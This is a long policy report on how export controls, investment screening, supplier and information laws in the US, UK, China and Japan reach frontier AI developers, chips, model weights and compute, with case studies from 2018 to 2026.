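# Economic security laws and the governance of frontier AI

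## What economic security laws are and what they can reach in AI

Economic security laws restrict or steer trade, investment, suppliers or information to protect national security. The best-known examples are export controls, which require a company to get government permission before sending certain goods or technology abroad, and investment screening, which lets a government review foreign investments and block them or attach conditions. Most of these laws predate today's leading AI models, but governments now use them to decide who gets AI chips and who may fund or buy an AI company. In June 2026, the US government used one to restrict who could use two AI models.

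Such measures matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can build. Legislators have also passed statutes that regulate AI specifically, such as the EU's AI Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act. It is an open empirical question whether the older, more general laws have done more to govern frontier AI in practice.

Economic security has no settled definition. Fabry, Köhler-Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Shields Up*, compared American, Chinese, Japanese and European policy and concluded that the concept "lies in the eye of the beholder", since it varies with the size of an economy, its interest groups and its strategic position. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) defines it as the EU's ability to ensure security through a strong economy by "anticipating, deterring and responding to" threats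 that arise from its economic ties with the world. Almost any industrial policy could serve that goal. Sorting the laws by what they control is more useful, and it also fits their history, because governments have mostly repurposed old tools. The Commission concedes that most of the EU's tools were not designed for economic security, and Fabry and colleagues trace most of the American ones to the Cold War. Japan is the exception, with a 2022 statute that has economic security in its title.

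### Five kinds of control

Export controls cover goods and technology leaving a country. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export to at least some countries. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of US law for the Institute for Law & AI, explains how broadly the system applies. Software and data count as items. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export (a "deemed export"), and so does posting non-public data on the internet. BIS can also restrict exports to a particular company, by putting it on the Entity List, or for a particular use. Exporters need a licence for anything they know will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Americans also need a licence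 to "support" such weapons work, even if no listed item changes hands.

If BIS sees a risk of a forbidden use or user, it can also require one company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a US regulation. The rules have one large gap, which is that they generally don't cover software that its owner has published so that anyone may pass it on.

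Investment screening covers foreign investment coming into a country. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, examines foreign investments in US businesses and can recommend that the President block or unwind a deal. Since a 2018 reform, CFIUS can review even a stake that gives the investor no control, if the business works on critical technology. British law makes notification compulsory in 17 sensitive sectors, according to Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control*. The EU has a screening regulation, but national governments make the final decision on a deal because security remains a matter for member states.

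*National security legislation and national innovation systems* distinguishes outbound investment rules, which cover money going abroad, from export controls, which regulate goods, software and technology. An investor can help a foreign laboratory with money, contacts and advice without shipping anything. President Biden's 2023 order on outbound investment covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and named China as the country of concern. The EU has only issued a recommendation, which *Corporate Double Exposure*, from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), describes as urging member states to share transaction data voluntarily.

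Supplier laws concern what a country buys and from whom. Japan's trade ministry, METI, explains in *Japan's economic security strategies and challenges for businesses* that under the Economic Security Promotion Act, the government screens critical equipment before operators of essential services such as electricity and gas install it. The government also subsidises companies that secure supplies of designated products, including semiconductors and cloud software. In the US, the government can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk if it finds that the supplier's products endanger national security systems. Agencies can then exclude that supplier.

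Some laws on sensitive information restrict its disclosure, while others let the government collect it. Japan's 2022 act lets the government suspend publication of a patent application if publishing it would endanger security. The US Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, authorises the President to collect information from companies for national defence purposes, by subpoena if necessary.

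The categories overlap. If a foreign fund buys a minority stake in a US chip designer and the fund's engineers then look at unpublished designs, CFIUS may have jurisdiction over the investment, and giving the engineers access to the designs may count as a deemed export.

### What a frontier developer depends on

A company that trains frontier models needs a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Training produces model weights, the numbers a model learns, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The company also relies on investors, staff from many countries, and customers and partners abroad. Each of these is within reach of at least one kind of economic security law.

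| Dependency | Laws that can touch it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls; supplier laws | The seller may need a licence to ship; the buyer's government may subsidise or exclude a source |
| Data centres | Export controls; investment screening; supplier laws | Licences follow the chips inside; screening can cover the owner; infrastructure rules can cover the equipment |
| Model weights | Export controls; information laws | Sending unpublished weights abroad can require a licence |
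| Capital | Investment screening; outbound investment rules | Either the developer's government or the investor's can object |
| Foreign staff | Export controls | Access to controlled technology can be a deemed export |
| Foreign customers and partners | Export controls; emergency powers over foreign transactions | The government can require a licence, or forbid the dealing |

The effect of US economic security laws on an AI developer depends heavily on where it is based. They affect a Chinese developer mainly when it tries to buy chips or raise American money. A developer in California can buy all the chips it can afford for use at home, but the same body of law applies when it hires foreign engineers, takes money from a foreign fund or sells abroad. Most of these laws would hardly affect a developer with domestic money, no foreign staff and only private domestic customers. Few large AI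 companies fit that description, but the case shows that the laws apply to cross-border dealings or a government's own purchases.

### Selling a chip, copying weights, offering a model over a network

Suppose a US company wants to help a foreign university use advanced AI. It could sell the university chips, send it the weights of a trained model, or let it use the model over the internet. The university might get much the same answers to its questions in all three cases, but the legal rules for each are very different.

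A chip is a physical object that crosses a border once, where customs officers can find it, and the exporter can count how many it has shipped. After the chip crosses, the buyer can use it to train or run whatever models it likes until the hardware wears out.

Weights are a file, so a developer that sends a copy abroad keeps its own but cannot take back the one it sent. The recipient can run the model on any adequate hardware, retrain it, remove its safeguards and make more copies. According to the Institute for Law & AI survey, BIS can restrict non-public software in much the same way as physical goods, but published software is mostly exempt. A developer may therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign firm, but may not need one to post them for the whole world. The exemption avoids conflict with the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, under which courts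 in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. The survey suggests that weights have a weaker claim to that protection, since they instruct a computer and no human can read them, but it treats the point as unsettled.

With remote access, the university sends a request, a data centre in the US does the computing, and an answer comes back. No hardware or weights leave the country. This arrangement gives the developer the most control, because it can monitor how the customer uses the model and close the account at any time. But it also fits export law worst, because it is hard to say what the company has exported. To restrict remote access, a regulator has to read "export" broadly or find another route, such as arguing that serving this customer "supports" a forbidden use.

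A foreign developer that cannot import advanced chips may instead train its model remotely on chips rented in someone else's data centre, which gives it most of the benefit of importing them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s statute on foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report deals that could lead to the training of a highly capable model.

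### Where the question comes from

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers an explanation of how the US could penalise foreign firms with no presence on its territory, as it did when it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. It argues that businesses prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so money and data flow through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and above all in the US. A government with authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut a rival out of it (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) summarises this as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

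A government with the hub on its territory still needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman showed this by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the US and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off. In internet communications, the US could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institution through which to demand that they cut other countries off. On their account, economic security laws help turn a company's market position into state power.

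Farrell and Newman's argument applies to AI only as long as the few companies that supply most of the best chips, cloud services and models remain hubs. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as competitors filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman dispute that view, but they exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers from their argument. If near-frontier models became a commodity, a government would achieve little by blocking access to one developer.

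*National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) uses "national security creep" to mean the expansion of security review until governments can intervene in more cross-border deals than ever before. The first deal CFIUS reviewed, in 1987, was the sale of a Silicon Valley chipmaker to Japan's Fujitsu. Between 1998 and 2009, it opened in-depth reviews of only 37 of more than 1,800 filings. It now reviews hundreds of deals a year, and one review ended with a Chinese company agreeing to sell the dating app Grindr. Security review that can reach a dating app can probably reach an AI developer too.

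*Economic Security and the Separation of Powers* (Claussen and Meyer, 2024) found that US judges usually upheld trade measures that the government defended on security grounds, though without accepting its most expansive arguments. This may be changing. A 2026 *Harvard Law Review* note, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, points to *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which three Supreme Court justices limited the President's emergency powers by applying the rule that Congress must clearly authorise powers of great economic importance.

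Bullock and colleagues then asked how far such laws could go in governing frontier AI. They defined full oversight as the US government tracking and licensing both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and licensing the models' release. Of the existing powers they reviewed, they thought the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers were among the most promising, and CFIUS less so. Their short answer to whether existing law could deliver full oversight was "no". By then, the government had used export controls mainly to restrict hardware. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes the same focus on chips and chipmaking equipment at BIS in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, up to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

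### The opposing view

The objection to treating these laws as AI governance is that they control who gets a technology, not whether it is safe. *Frontier AI Regulation (2023)*, an influential paper, defines frontier models as those that could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety, whereas an export licence depends on the recipient. A model that gives reckless advice, or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, will do so for an approved customer as much as for a rejected one, and no export rule requires anyone to test it first.

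This description of what the laws are for seems right for accidents and harm at home, but weaker for misuse. If a hostile government or a terrorist group might use a model to attack infrastructure or build a weapon, the model's safety depends largely on who can get access to it. Governments can also attach safety requirements to their powers over access or information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily such a requirement can disappear when no statute mandates it.

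### Four tests

Economic security laws, such as export rules, can be compared with laws that name AI, such as AI acts, using four questions that apply equally to both. Counting statutes or press releases is not an adequate basis for comparison.

1. **Was the measure binding?** A company that ignored it must have faced a legal consequence. Recommendations, proposed rules and voluntary frameworks do not qualify, however closely companies follow them.
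2. **Did a developer change its conduct?** Evidence would be a cancelled sale, a redesigned product, a delayed or withdrawn model, or an investor turned away. The change also has to trace back to the measure, which is often hard to show when a company had commercial reasons to do the same thing.
3. **Which risk did it address?** Candidates include a rival state's gain in capability, theft of weights, misuse by criminals, dependence on a foreign supplier, and a model that behaves dangerously with nobody intending harm.
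4. **Could those affected contest it?** This covers notice, published reasons, and an appeal or a court willing to look at the substance. It applies to customers and foreign users as well as to the developer.

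## 2018 to 2022: export control and investment screening laws before frontier AI

Congress rewrote the US rules on exports and foreign investment in a single defence bill, which became law on 13 August 2018. The Export Control Reform Act gave BIS permanent authority over exports, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) widened the powers of CFIUS. Congress meant the two to work together, since a foreign rival that cannot buy a technology may try to invest in the company that makes it. Language models had little to do with either act, as OpenAI had released its first GPT model only two months earlier, to little notice outside the field.

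### When an export needs a licence

The previous export control statute had expired in 2001, and BIS had mostly relied on the President's emergency powers since then. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) points out that the new Act wrote long-standing BIS policy into law and did not require new rules for particular countries. The Act also made the statutory authority permanent, since it has no expiry date, as Fergusson and Kerr (2021) note in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

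BIS applies the Act through a long rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the order in which an exporter should read it. A US company that wants to sell an AI chip abroad would work through roughly these questions:

1. Do the regulations cover it? The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), which contains the Act, defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology", and technology includes information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The chip, its driver software and its unpublished design files are therefore separate items. The regulations cover everything inside the US and US-made items anywhere. They also cover many foreign products if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of the value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. A foreign-built server worth $100,000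 would usually come under US rules with $30,000 of controlled American chips inside, but not with $20,000.
2. How does the control list classify it? The company looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List and finds its code. It can do this alone or ask BIS, but a wrong answer does not excuse it from needing a licence. Anything covered but not listed goes into a residual class called EAR99, which takes in most ordinary goods.
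3. Where is it going? Each code comes with reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. BIS publishes a grid of countries against reasons, and an X in the relevant cell means that the sale needs a licence.
4. Who will receive it, and what for? These checks apply to EAR99 items too. An ordinary laptop can need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or is building a missile.
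5. Does an exception apply? Some exceptions remove the need for a licence, though they rarely help with a forbidden buyer or use.

If the company still needs a licence, several government departments consider the application. Congress said they should normally decide within 30 days, and BIS may not charge a fee. A company that exports without a licence faces a civil penalty of up to $300,000 (which BIS adjusts for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

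Decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are hard to contest. The Act exempts most of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes US agencies consult the public and allows people to challenge agency decisions in court. A company accused of a violation gets a hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty, and an applicant should get a reason if BIS refuses a licence. But BIS keeps applications and decisions confidential unless it finds that disclosure is in the national interest, so a foreign customer who never receives the chips may not learn why. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress said the system should be transparent and predictable, but it gave outsiders few ways to enforce this.

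### Exports that never leave the building

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the term "deemed export" only to technology and source code, the form of a program that engineers write and read. It excludes object code, the form that a machine runs, so an employee can use a finished program without a deemed export taking place.

Technology can be released through a conversation or a look at a screen. If an AI chip designer hires a Chinese engineer on a work visa and shows her controlled design files, BIS treats that as an export to China, and the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the files there. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The company doesn't need a licence to show the files to someone with a US green card.

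The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) show how much work an employer must do to get a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee. Each application covers one person and includes a passport and visa, a CV listing research and military service, a description of what the person will do with the technology, and the company's plan for preventing unauthorised access to it. The employer then reports every year on the person's visa and job. BIS's policy is to approve the licence if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions.

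Between 2018 and 2022, export controls on sharing technology with foreign employees mainly concerned chip designers and defence contractors, since most machine-learning code was either published or not on the control list. But AI laboratories hire from all over the world, so adding a technology to the list would affect which employees could work on it as soon as the change came into force.

### Letters to one company

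The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a licence requirement outside the list by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge licence applications, and how to apply. Ignoring one carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. BIS also sends "red flag" letters to warn a company that a customer may have passed goods on illegally. A company that gets a red flag letter must investigate and resolve the concern before it ships, whereas a company that gets an is-informed letter needs a licence whatever it finds.

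The best-known restriction imposed by a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the current generation of models came in August 2022. Nvidia told the US securities regulator that the government had restricted sales of its A100 chip and forthcoming H100 to China and Russia, and that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as Fortune (2022) reported. AMD also disclosed restrictions. According to *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, BIS relied on a rule that lets it act on an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military user in one of a few named countries. BIS didn't have to show that any particular Chinese buyer was military.

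BIS can use an is-informed letter to restrict a previously uncontrolled item. It sent such letters before putting the same kind of restriction into a general rule on 7 October 2022. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler called the tool rarely used. A year later, a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) was seeing "more and more" of it, as a way for BIS to act on emerging technologies before completing its own rulemaking.

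However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor can keep selling a similar chip until it gets its own letter, and the public may learn of a letter only from a securities filing. By the four tests, the 2022 letters were binding, threatened real sales, and addressed the risk that a rival military would gain capability, but they gave the companies' Chinese customers no decision they could appeal.

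### The power Congress meant for new technology

Congress had expected BIS to deal with AI through a different process. Control lists tend to cover technology that governments already understand, and many entries come from slow negotiations with allies. The 2018 Act therefore required the President to set up a permanent interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet on a list. BIS must then control them, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Until those controls are in place, it may use individual letters.

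The Act also includes restraints that the ordinary export rules lack. Officials must consider what other countries are developing, whether a control would hold back American research, and whether it would work, and they must allow public comment. The US must propose each technology to the international export control groups. If a group has not agreed to control it after three years, officials may reconsider whether the US should keep controlling it alone.

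The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in November 2018 with a request for comments, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. Clifford Chance's *Commerce Department Request for Comments Forecasts Increased National Security Controls* (2018) counted fourteen technology areas in it. One was AI and machine learning, with examples including neural networks, reinforcement learning, speech processing and AI chips. Read literally, the AI category would have covered a large part of the software industry.

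Very little of it became law. The one early control on AI software was narrow and used a different mechanism, a temporary class that BIS keeps for items it hasn't decided how to list. In January 2020 BIS put into that class software that trains neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to send it anywhere but Canada. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that the Commerce Department had asked for comments on these technologies and then taken no further action.

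Part of the trouble was that Congress had not defined "emerging" or "foundational", as Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* explains. In May 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing between the two and began using the term "Section 1758 technologies", after the section of the Act. The controls it announced that August covered technologies such as a new transistor design and a type of combustion for rockets and hypersonic vehicles (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The transistor design matters for future chips, but none of the controls covered AI models. A method like deep learning is also hard to control through a list, because researchers publish so much of it and the regulations do not cover published information.

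BIS restricted the leading AI chips by letter in the same month that it was putting narrow technical controls through the process Congress had designed for new technology. The Act allowed both, but the letter was faster and did not require agreement on which technologies count as emerging.

### Buying into the company

FIRRMA let CFIUS review non-controlling stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, provided that the stake comes with certain rights. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes these as access, governance or decision-making rights. In practice, these are rights to see non-public technical information, to have a seat or an observer on the board, or to take part in decisions about the technology. A foreign investor who buys 5% of such a company can therefore come under review if the stake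 includes a board seat, but normally does not if it only provides dividends.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because clearance protects the deal from later action, whereas CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time (Congressional Research Service, *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, 2026). FIRRMA made filing compulsory in two situations. One is a deal that gives a foreign government a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business, which the Treasury's regulations define as the investor acquiring a voting interest of 25% or more while a single foreign state holds 49% or more of the investor. The other is a deal with a company that has critical technology. Since October 2020, filing has been required in these deals if the technology would need an export licence to go to the investor.

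Suppose that a fund wholly owned by one foreign government wants to buy into a US company that designs AI chips, and that it will get a board seat. Compare a purchase of 24% of the votes with one of 25%. (The fund's country is not one of the few close allies that the rules partly exempt, and the company has no sensitive data or infrastructure.)

| Voting interest | Chip is not a critical technology | Critical technology, but no licence needed for the fund's country | Critical technology, and a licence needed for the fund's country |
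|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | No duty to file | No duty to file | Must file |
| 25% | No duty to file | Must file | Must file |

Raising the stake from 24% to 25% affects the fund's duty to file only if the chip is a critical technology that doesn't need a licence for the fund's country. If the chip isn't a critical technology, the fund has no duty to file at either level, although CFIUS could still review the deal if the stake amounted to control, which can happen well below 50%. If the chip needs a licence for the fund's country, the fund has to file at 24%, and would have to at 5% with the same board seat.

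BIS can move the chip from the left of the table to the right without any change in investment law, by adding it to the control list for a reason such as national security or regional stability and requiring a licence for that country. When BIS first asked for comments, Orrick's *Initiative to Designate Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2018) warned companies that designation would limit what they could export and could also oblige their foreign investors to notify CFIUS. An is-informed letter probably would not have the same effect, because the regulations define critical technology mostly by the lists, and a letter doesn't change the chip's classification.

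The rule on government stakes is also easier to avoid than its 25% threshold suggests. Many funds are partnerships, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put up most of the money. Under the regulations, whether the rule applies to these funds depends on who owns the general partner. A government that supplies 90% of a fund's money as a limited partner, but owns none of the general partner, does not trigger the rule, though the fund's investment may still trigger the rule on export licences.

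Parties can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which gets a 45-day review and, if concerns remain, a 45-day investigation. Dechert tells clients to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, including preparation and preliminary questions. For a young AI company that is short of cash, a delay that long could matter as much as CFIUS's decision.

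CFIUS clears most deals. If it sees a risk it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that officials monitor for years. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) lists the usual conditions, such as limits on who may hold certain positions, supply guarantees, approved vendors, and proxy arrangements that let a foreign owner keep the profits but give its votes to someone the government accepts. Conditions for the chip designer might bar the fund's board member from seeing design files. CFIUS imposed mitigation on about 12% of notices in 2025. The terms are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether an agreement changed how a company handled its technology or only added paperwork.

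If conditions on a deal would not resolve the security concern, the case can go to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can block the deal only on credible evidence of a threat to national security that no other law can deal with adequately. Presidents have used this power only 11 times. The Congressional Research Service's list of those cases includes four semiconductor deals, among them Broadcom's 2018 bid for Qualcomm, and none involving a developer of AI models. The power affects more deals than this number suggests, because parties who expect a refusal usually withdraw. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision itself, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell four wind farm projects, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

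### The British version names AI

The UK passed a new law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and began to apply it in January 2022. The American rule on technology depends on an export list, while the British act has its own list of 17 sectors, including AI. A buyer acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company active in one of those sectors must notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer can be fined up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

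The British rule would treat the state-owned fund differently. Chip design falls under computing hardware, one of the 17 sectors, but the duty to notify begins above 25%, so the fund could buy 24% of a British chip designer without notifying. The duty applies regardless of the buyer's nationality or government ownership, so a private British investor who bought 26% would have to notify too. Ministers can also call in deals that did not require notification, including purchases of smaller stakes that bring material influence over a company and purchases of assets such as intellectual property.

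The Act's regulations list AI by name, but they cover only companies that develop it for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A start-up that makes face-recognition software is clearly covered. Whether a developer of a general-purpose language model is covered depends on what the model is for, which is harder to say. If the model can find software flaws, its developer would seem to fall under cyber security. The government drafted these categories before ChatGPT's release, when most commercial AI systems did one job.

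The first deal that ministers blocked under the investment law, in July 2022, was the University of Manchester's agreement to license its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The technology lets a camera chip process images itself, and the government concluded that it could help to build military capabilities. Export controls exist for transfers of this kind, but ministers could use the investment law because it covers intellectual property as well as companies.

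Going by official figures, AI seems to have been a smaller part of the system than its place on the list implies. In the year to March 2025 the UK government received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals for full review and issued 17 final orders, which impose conditions or block a deal. Defence accounted for more notifications than any other sector in every annual report to that point. AI deals are even harder to identify in the American figures, because CFIUS groups critical technology deals by the target's industry, and an AI developer could appear under software, research or professional services.

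### China restricts an algorithm

China's first prominent use of export law on AI came during an American investment case. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the companies interested in buying it. The order relied on CFIUS's powers and targeted ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a US-linked video app that it had merged into TikTok.

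On 28 August, two weeks after the order, China's commerce and science ministries updated their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely, which they had last revised in 2008. The new entries included technology for pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis, which describes the system that recommends videos to TikTok users. The technology was restricted rather than prohibited, so ByteDance could still sell the system with permission. But Chinese rules require exporters to get preliminary approval before they begin substantive negotiations, and ByteDance was already talking to buyers.

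The commerce ministry denied targeting any one company. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade law, told the state news agency that ByteDance should study the new catalogue and consider whether to halt its talks, and ByteDance said it would comply. In mid-September ByteDance turned down Microsoft and instead pursued a partnership with Oracle and Walmart that would have let it keep control of the algorithm.

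It is unclear how much the catalogue contributed to this outcome. ByteDance had commercial reasons to keep its most valuable technology, American judges blocked the administration's separate attempt to ban the app, and nobody ever enforced the order to sell. At the least, the new entry gave Beijing a legal veto over the part of TikTok that buyers most wanted. Users outside China continued to receive the algorithm's recommendations, because the catalogue restricted transfers of the technology but did not stop foreigners from using it over a network.

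## 2022 to 2026: Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act and computing power for AI

The American, British and Chinese measures up to 2022 mostly stopped technologies or investors from crossing borders. In May 2022 Japan passed a law that instead works largely by paying companies to produce at home what the country would otherwise import. Within two years Japan's trade ministry, METI, was using the law to pay for AI computing.

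Japan had worried about economic pressure for longer than most countries. In 2010, after the Japanese authorities arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the disputed Senkaku islands, China cut off exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. *Japan Sets the Pace for Private Sector Economic Security Management* (Nagino and Glosserman, 2025) describes how that shock influenced policy. The government set up an economic team in its National Security Secretariat in 2020, and Prime Minister Kishida Fumio then made economic security part of his growth strategy. The Economic Security Promotion Act, which followed, aims for autonomy, meaning that Japan can cope without any one foreign supplier, and indispensability, meaning that other countries can't easily cope without Japan.

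### The Act's four parts

Under the act's supply provisions, the government can designate a product as critical if daily life or the economy depends on it, Japan relies too heavily on foreign sources for it, and action from abroad could interrupt the supply. Companies can then voluntarily submit plans to produce or stockpile the product, and those with approved plans become eligible for subsidies and low-interest loans. By June 2024 the government had approved 85 plans with about $6 billion in subsidies, according to Nagino and Glosserman.

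The infrastructure part of the act is compulsory. The government names important operators in 15 sectors, including electricity, water, finance and telecoms. These operators must report their plans before they install important equipment or hire someone else to maintain it. The government normally has 30 days to review a plan, and it can recommend or order changes if it sees a high risk that someone abroad could use the equipment to disrupt the service. Reviews began in May 2024, and the scheme covered 258 operators by July 2026, according to *Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act Amendment (2026, Act No. 38)* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software.

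The third part funds research in 50 technology areas, with about $3.5 billion set aside by 2025. The last part, on secret patents, applies to 25 fields such as stealth aircraft and submarine warfare. The government compensates applicants for their losses.

### How a cluster of AI chips became a supply measure

The government put "cloud programs" on its list of critical products in a 2022 cabinet order. The term means the software behind services that let customers use someone else's computers over a network. METI's *Policy for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2023, revised February 2024) explains why this software met the legal criteria.

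METI argued that customers can't quickly replace a basic cloud service, because the programs depend on each other and testing a replacement is expensive. It also pointed to Japan's dependence on foreign providers. Companies with operations in Japan held about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and their share was falling. Three American companies and one Chinese company held about 70% of the world market, and METI expected their lead to grow because large providers can spread their costs over more customers.

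The argument about disruption was weaker. METI reasoned that Japanese providers might leave the business altogether, and that a foreign service could then stop, or outsiders could gain improper access to Japanese data, in circumstances Japan could not control. It did not identify any government threatening to cut Japan off.

The policy treats the advanced computers on which engineers develop cloud programs as a production base, much like a factory, so subsidising the computers counts as securing the supply of software. In its *Points to Note* for applicants, METI then used the same category for AI foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A cluster of AI chips could therefore count as a production base for language models.

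METI approved cloud plans from the University of Tokyo, Sakura Internet and SoftBank in 2023, according to its list of approved plans. But when it invited applications for advanced computers in February 2024, it accepted only plans for AI computers.

### Who received the money, and what it bought

In April 2024 METI approved subsidies totaling up to 72.5 billion yen (roughly $460 million at the time) for five projects. METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024) lists the maximum for each project. All five companies or partnerships planned to rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models.

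| Recipient | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| KDDI | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |

Sakura, a hosting company based in Osaka, received more than two thirds of the total. Its annual sales were then a little over 20 billion yen, so it probably would not have bought chips on this scale without the subsidy. This is less clear for KDDI, one of Japan's largest telecoms companies.

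SoftBank, another telecoms company, is not among the five, but it received a separate award three weeks later. The database Global Trade Alert lists this award at 42.1 billion yen, and an earlier one, in July 2023, at up to 5.3 billion yen. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions said in *Further Capital Spending and Expansion of AI Computing Platforms by SoftBank Corp* (2024) that it was using SoftBank's AI computing platform to develop a language model with 390 billion parameters.

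METI did not publish how much computing capacity each award would buy, but its funding rules imply a minimum. It measured capacity in EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) at the low numerical precision common in AI work. It would count at most 7.7 billion yen of costs per EFLOPS, and would pay half of those costs for universities and smaller companies or, as a rule, a third for large ones. The subsidy was therefore at most 3.85 billion yen per EFLOPS, so the five projects together would have to provide at least about 19 EFLOPS to collect the full 72.5 billion yen. GMO's award is almost exactly what a large company would get for 0.75 EFLOPS, the smallest cluster METI would accept.

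This is planned capacity, and applicants who intended to buy chips that no manufacturer had yet announced could count them as 1.5 to 3 times as fast as a current chip, depending on the expected announcement date.

The best figure for installed capacity comes from *Towards Stronger Generative AI Development* by Akimoto (2025), a METI official. Companies with approved plans had installed about 9.8 EFLOPS by the end of March 2025, and METI expected 60 EFLOPS by the end of March 2028. These totals include SoftBank and the other approved cloud plans, so they don't show how much the five projects delivered.

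An Nvidia H100 chip reaches just under a thousandth of an EFLOPS on this measure, so 60 EFLOPS equals roughly 60,000 H100s, spread over several companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in Memphis in 2024. The programme gives Japanese developers enough computing power to train large models, but not to match the leading American laboratories.

It also leaves Japan dependent on the United States in a different way. Akimoto lists recent additions by Sakura, SoftBank, GMO and Highreso, all of which bought Nvidia chips. SoftBank had installed more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors by July 2025. A Japanese start-up that rents from Sakura no longer relies on an American cloud company that could close its account. But Sakura still needs chips from an American supplier, and the US government decides where that supplier may sell.

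### What the companies had to promise

The conditions on continued supply were mostly about quantity and price. A recipient had to offer at least 0.75 EFLOPS by September 2025, or 7.5 EFLOPS by March 2028 if its service started later, and keep that capacity available throughout its plan. The plan had to run for at least three years after the computers were installed and aim for at least 100 customers. The recipient had to manage the service mainly from Japan and charge less than the market price, so that start-ups could afford it. METI also favoured applicants who would serve Japanese model developers outside their own corporate group.

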